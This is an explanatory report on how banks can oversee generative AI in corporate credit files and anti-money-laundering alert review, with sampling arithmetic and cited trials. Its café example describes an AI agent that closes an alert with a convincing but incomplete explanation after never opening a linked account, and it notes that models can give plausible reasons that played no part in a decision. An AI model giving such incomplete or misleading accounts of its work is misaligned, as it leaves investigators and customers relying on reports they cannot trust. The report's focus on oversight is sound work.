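*Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists the parts of a company's credit file that generative AI can prepare, including financial spreading, industry research and the draft memorandum.

Spreading means copying the figures from a company's accounts into the bank's standard format. Ordinary software can then confirm that the totals add up, but this check misses anything outside the totals. For example, a note may disclose that the company has guaranteed €1.5 million of a sister company's debt, which the balance sheet totals don't include. A person should read the notes or give the AI a fixed list of questions, such as whether the company has guaranteed anyone else's debt. The AI should cite a page for every "yes" and list the pages it searched for every "no", so that the reviewer can check both.

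The next step is to adjust the earnings. Banks often compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The packaging company reports EBITDA of €2 million. Its managers want to add back €0.5 million of restructuring costs, which they describe as one-off.

| | Earnings as reported | Earnings with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of €8 million | 4.0 times earnings | 3.2 times earnings |
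| Debt of €9.5 million, including the guarantee | 4.75 times earnings | 3.8 times earnings |

If the bank's limit is 3.5, the loan passes only if the bank accepts the adjustment and overlooks the guarantee. An AI draft can cite the managers' presentation accurately, so a source check would find nothing wrong. But if the company had similar costs in each of the past three years, they are not one-off costs. A person should decide on every adjustment alone, before the software calculates anything that depends on it.

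The rating model then turns these ratios into a probability of default. The likely errors are in the inputs, so the reviewer should find the few figures that would change the company's rating grade if they were wrong, and trace each of them to the accounts. The reviewer does not need to recalculate the rating by hand.

The last step is drafting the credit memorandum. According to The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a good memorandum explains why the deal makes sense, which risks matter and how the bank will limit them. One that gives every fact the same weight may not persuade a credit committee, or an examiner who reads it after a default. The officer should write the recommendation before reading the AI's version, and let the software draft the descriptive parts. Writing the recommendation first also protects the bank if it refuses the loan, because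 the American rules on reasons for refusal also cover business credit, and a language model can produce plausible reasons that played no part in the decision.

The Legal 500 also describes how a tool can gradually move from one step to the next. A bank buys software for spreading. The software later starts flagging loan conditions that the borrower may soon breach, and then drafting parts of the memorandum. Eventually the risk ratings change with its output, although nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for that purpose. Under the OCC's framework, such a tool could move from tier 3 to tier 2 without anyone deciding that it should.

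### How many sources to open

If a memorandum contains 60 statements with sources, and 2% of the AI's statements are wrong, the chance that the file contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. A reviewer who opens ten sources at random has an 18% chance of finding an error. Random checks are therefore a poor way to clear a single file. The reviewer should open the source for every statement that could change the decision, which for the packaging company means those about the debt, the earnings, the adjustment, the guarantee and the collateral.

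Random checks work better across many files. If a reviewer checks ten statements from each of 40 memoranda and finds that eight of the 400 are wrong, the AI's error rate is probably between 0.6% and 3.4%. The FSB suggests periodic spot checks to confirm that a system's outputs stay consistent. It also notes that a small change in a prompt's wording can change the output significantly, so the bank should draw a new sample whenever it rewrites its prompts or the supplier updates the model.

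Checking can take up much of the time that AI drafting saves. *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI systems that wrote reports on the non-financial strengths and weaknesses of three South Korean companies. Practitioners estimated that a person needs about 32 minutes to write such a report. One system took 12 seconds and the other took 92. But a reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each of 20 sources needs half an hour, which is nearly the whole saving, so banks need to allow time for checking as well as drafting.

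### A café that pays in cash

A bank's monitoring system raises an alert because a café owner has deposited €9,000 in cash six times in a month. An AI agent gathers the account's transactions, finds that the café takes more cash every summer, writes that the deposits fit the season, and closes the alert. An investigator who reads this explanation will probably agree with it. But the agent never checked the owner's second account, from which similar sums went abroad two days after each deposit.

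*AMLBench* (2026), a test based on real laundering cases on blockchains, shows how this can happen. Its agent starts with a few clues, chooses a query, uses the result to choose the next, and stops when the model makes no further queries. An early wrong guess can misdirect the rest of the search and end it too soon, so the investigator needs the log of queries as well as the final explanation. The FSB recommends recording agents' intermediate steps partly to catch agents that open more records than they need, and the investigator can use the same log to identify agents that opened too few.

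| Step | What the agent may leave out | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering transactions | Linked accounts, earlier alerts on the same customer | Samples cases and compares the accounts opened with the bank's own list |
| Explaining them | Facts that contradict an innocent explanation | Checks the source of the fact that settles the case |
| Closing the alert | Any reason to keep looking | Samples closed alerts, because no one else will see them |
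| Reporting the customer to the authorities | Facts in the customer's favour | Decides alone |

Investigators already read the alerts that an AI agent escalates. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a system in which agents draft the suspicious activity report, another AI checks it, and investigators revise the result. The alerts that an agent closes are the greater danger. Suppose an agent closes 9,000 of a bank's 10,000 monthly alerts, including 45 that were genuine. At 20 minutes each, reading every closed alert would take 3,000 hours, which is the monthly casework of 24 investigators at 125 hours each. Reading a random 5% would take 150 hours, little more than one investigator's month.

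That sample of 450 would contain about two of the 45 genuine cases on average, with a 10% chance of containing none. If the investigators find two, the true number of missed cases could be anywhere from about 5 to 145. A random sample can therefore show whether the agent is failing badly, but it cannot confirm that the agent is good. The bank can add closed alerts that are more likely to be wrong, such as those on customers with several earlier alerts, and planted cases in which the decisive payment sits in a second account. It should report these results separately, because the added alerts are not representative of closed alerts in general.

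### What studies in banks have measured

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tested an AI reviewer on real files at Erste Bank in Austria. A language model turned the 90 numbered paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending policy into 36 rules about what a loan application must contain, then checked 11 applications against each rule.

The model rated 290 of these 396 checks as compliant. The other 106 included 41 policy exceptions (departures the bank may permit but has to document), 38 breaches and 25 cases of missing information. That is nearly ten findings per application, although several often concerned the same issue. The model flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank already knew of in these files, as well as some that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

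In one of the two misses, the application listed covenants (promises such as keeping debt below a certain level) from an earlier loan. The model could not determine which loan they belonged to and raised no flag, whereas the account manager would know at once. In the other, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned it.

With only 13 known exceptions, the true catch rate could be from about 55% to 98%. Voboril reviewed selected findings with an expert and reports that the model tended to flag too much, but did not count the false alarms. Nobody checked all 290 compliant verdicts either. A bank that uses such a tool should also have someone read a random sample of the compliant verdicts, because a missed exception appears as one of them.

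Lee and colleagues measured opinions instead of errors. Five credit professionals rated the reports without knowing which system had written them. In the slower system, three agents argued that the company could repay, three argued that it could not, and the final report kept both sides. The professionals rated these reports significantly higher for their explanations and practical use than the single agent's reports. An agent assigned to argue against the loan may find bad news that a single agent would leave out. But both sides used the same database and web searches, so neither was likely to find a document that nobody had loaded. The professionals saw no reports written by people, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reports were as good.

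A larger trial, registered as *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), is under way with 200 loan officers and a planned 5,000 applications. Officers with odd staff numbers get an AI assistant, a general model trained further on the bank's past loans. Half of them get one version and half get another. They upload the application documents, and the researchers record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision. The main outcomes are the approval rate and how the approved loans perform. Officers were scheduled to have the assistant until 30 September 2026, and the trial is due to end a year later, so the repayment results are not yet available.

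The trial should show whether officers follow the assistant when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. It will provide less evidence about omissions, because officers choose which documents to upload and the outcomes do not include what the assistant overlooked. The trial randomises officers rather than applications, so the comparison is fair only if both groups receive similar cases.

Castro (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, describes a trial at a commercial bank that has introduced a generative AI tool for credit assessment. Half of its branches, chosen at random, get a colleague who helps others use the tool. The researchers will measure the quality of the officers' decisions, but because every branch has the tool, the results will show the helper's effect rather than the tool's. *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South*, a trial listed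 in the AEA RCT Registry, runs until December 2027 at a large financial organisation in Uganda, where some staff will get a generative AI tool and others will work as usual.

### When AI checks the AI

Because people cannot read everything AI produces, firms are starting to use a second model to check the first. Some securities regulators are trying this method in their own work, and their international body calls it "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026).

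Jiménez-Villén, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graph*, compared such a checker with financial experts. They had a language model write credit reports on five companies, first from basic instructions alone and then with company data, news events and guiding questions. Experts and an automatic evaluator scored both versions from 0 to 1. These are the averages over the five companies:

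| | Basic report | Report with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Automatic evaluator | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The automatic evaluator scored the weak reports higher than the experts did and found much less difference between the two versions. For Merck, the experts scored the second report 0.2 higher, while the evaluator gave both the same score. It was also worse than the experts at detecting invented facts in the basic reports. Five companies are a small sample, and other models may do better. A bank can only find out how well its own checker works by testing it on drafts with known errors, as it would test a human reviewer.

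Running an AI checker twice is no substitute for comparing its ratings with human ones. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a credit system that leaves the decision to people, cites an earlier study in which AI judges gave very consistent ratings that did not necessarily agree with those of human judges.

Simple checks are more dependable than review by a second model. Jiménez-Villén and colleagues gave every news event an identifier from a fixed list and discarded any answer that referred to an event not on the list. A bank can do the same with page numbers and account numbers to confirm that a cited source exists, and another program can check that a figure matches the source. It is harder to check whether the source supports the conclusion. A second model used for this may repeat the first one's mistake, particularly if both come from the same supplier.

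Software that checks drafts for errors can also make human reviewers less careful. Suppose a month's drafts contain 100 unsupported statements and the software finds 80. If reviewers find half of the rest, 10 remain. If they relax because they know the software has already checked the drafts, and find only a tenth of the rest, 18 remain. The result is similar if the errors that are hardest for the software to find are also the hardest for people, even when reviewers try as hard as before.

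People should then spend their time on questions that software cannot settle. A reviewer should see the cases on which the two models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree, because comparing the models does not reveal a mistake that both make. Somebody also has to choose the questions that the AI must answer, decide on matters such as the restructuring costs, and phone the company. Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026) reports a similar division of work in accounting, where AI gathers credit scores and property values for loan files while people decide how much to set aside for losses. The FSB's June text allows machines to do most of the monitoring of agents but leaves firms and individuals accountable for the result.

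### Checks along the way or only on exceptions

Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said in May 2026 that people should check the results of banks' AI credit assessments at numerous points, not just at the end of a long chain of AI processes, The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports. She added that more complex models need more human control so that the bank can explain outcomes to its regulator.

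The packaging company illustrates the case for checking early. Once the software accepts the €0.5 million adjustment, the debt ratio, the rating, the price and the wording of the memorandum all follow from it. A reviewer at the end therefore sees a consistent file, even if the adjustment is wrong. Acting on an early check also takes less work, because the officer corrects one figure instead of rewriting the file.

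The opposing view is that people should set limits for the AI, monitor results and decide only the exceptions. The FSB's reasons, as summarised by The Asian Banker, are that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and that real-time human monitoring becomes less practical as agents multiply. In the UK, staff are expected to move from performing tasks towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes, according to a review for the FCA described in the law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. The FCA says that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Approving every step would also invite automation bias.

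EBA staff treat the two kinds of work differently. In the same article, Alain Otaegui, a digital finance expert at the authority, says that banks already automate identity checks and fraud detection to a high degree, but must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop".

The costs support checking corporate memoranda at several points and limiting human review of alerts mostly to decisions on exceptions. Suppose an hour of a credit officer's time costs €90, the bank would lose 40% of the €5 million in a default, and a wrong adjustment hides one percentage point of default risk. The error then costs the bank €20,000 on average, so spending an hour per file on the adjustments pays for itself if it finds one such error in every 222 files. Reading all 9,000 closed alerts at the same hourly rate costs €270,000 a month, or €6,000 for each of the 45 missed cases even if investigators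 find every one. The bank could probably find more crime by spending part of that money on its sample and on better detection.

Having people decide only the exceptions works if the right cases are flagged as exceptions. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes an assistant for small-business underwriters that sends cases to experts when they cross set thresholds. A threshold based on the model's own uncertainty would not have caught the café, because that uncertainty did not reflect an account the agent never opened. The triggers should come partly from data outside the agent's control, such as the customer's earlier alerts, the size of the payments and links to people whom the bank has already reported.

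Banks also need enough staff to resolve exceptions. The Legal 500 warns that when false alarms pile up and the queue grows, managers start to ignore serious warnings. Each warning also leaves a dated record, which may later serve as evidence that the bank knew of a problem and did nothing. Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopts AI, and HSBC is considering cutting about 20,000 jobs, partly in the middle and back offices where many reviewers work. A bank should measure how many exceptions its agents produce, and how long staff take to resolve them, before it decides how many of those staff to cut.
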